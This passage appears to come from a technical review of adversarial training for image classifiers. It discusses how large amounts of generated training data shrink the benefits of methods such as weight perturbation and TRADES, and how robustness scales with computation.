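With extra images, none of the methods raises robust accuracy by more than about half a point, and other differences between the training runs could explain gains of that size. The clearest example is weight perturbation, which added 3.1 points on the original data but 0.5 with added photographs. It mainly reduces robust overfitting, so it helps less when there are enough images to prevent it. Helper examples still raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points on the small network.

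More training data also reduces the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that many of these methods try to manage. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, lowering the TRADES weight β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.4. When Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer with 50 million generated images, the same change raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.2. This fits the view that a shortage of data causes much of the trade-off.

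No RobustBench network trained with 20 million or more generated images uses per-image weights, budgets or curricula. These networks use new losses, architectures or mixtures of models. Instance-adaptive training and difficulty-proportional label smoothing could not work at this scale in their present form, because they need each image to appear in many epochs, and the largest WideResNet run used each generated image fewer than twice on average. Methods based on the network's current response to an image, such as friendly adversarial training or RAAT, do not have this problem.

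Attacks that need less computation would help at this scale, but not by much on their own. The last sevenfold increase in computation added 2.1 points, or about 0.8 points per doubling. A method that halved the computation per image without losing robustness could therefore gain slightly less than one point by using a larger network and more images.
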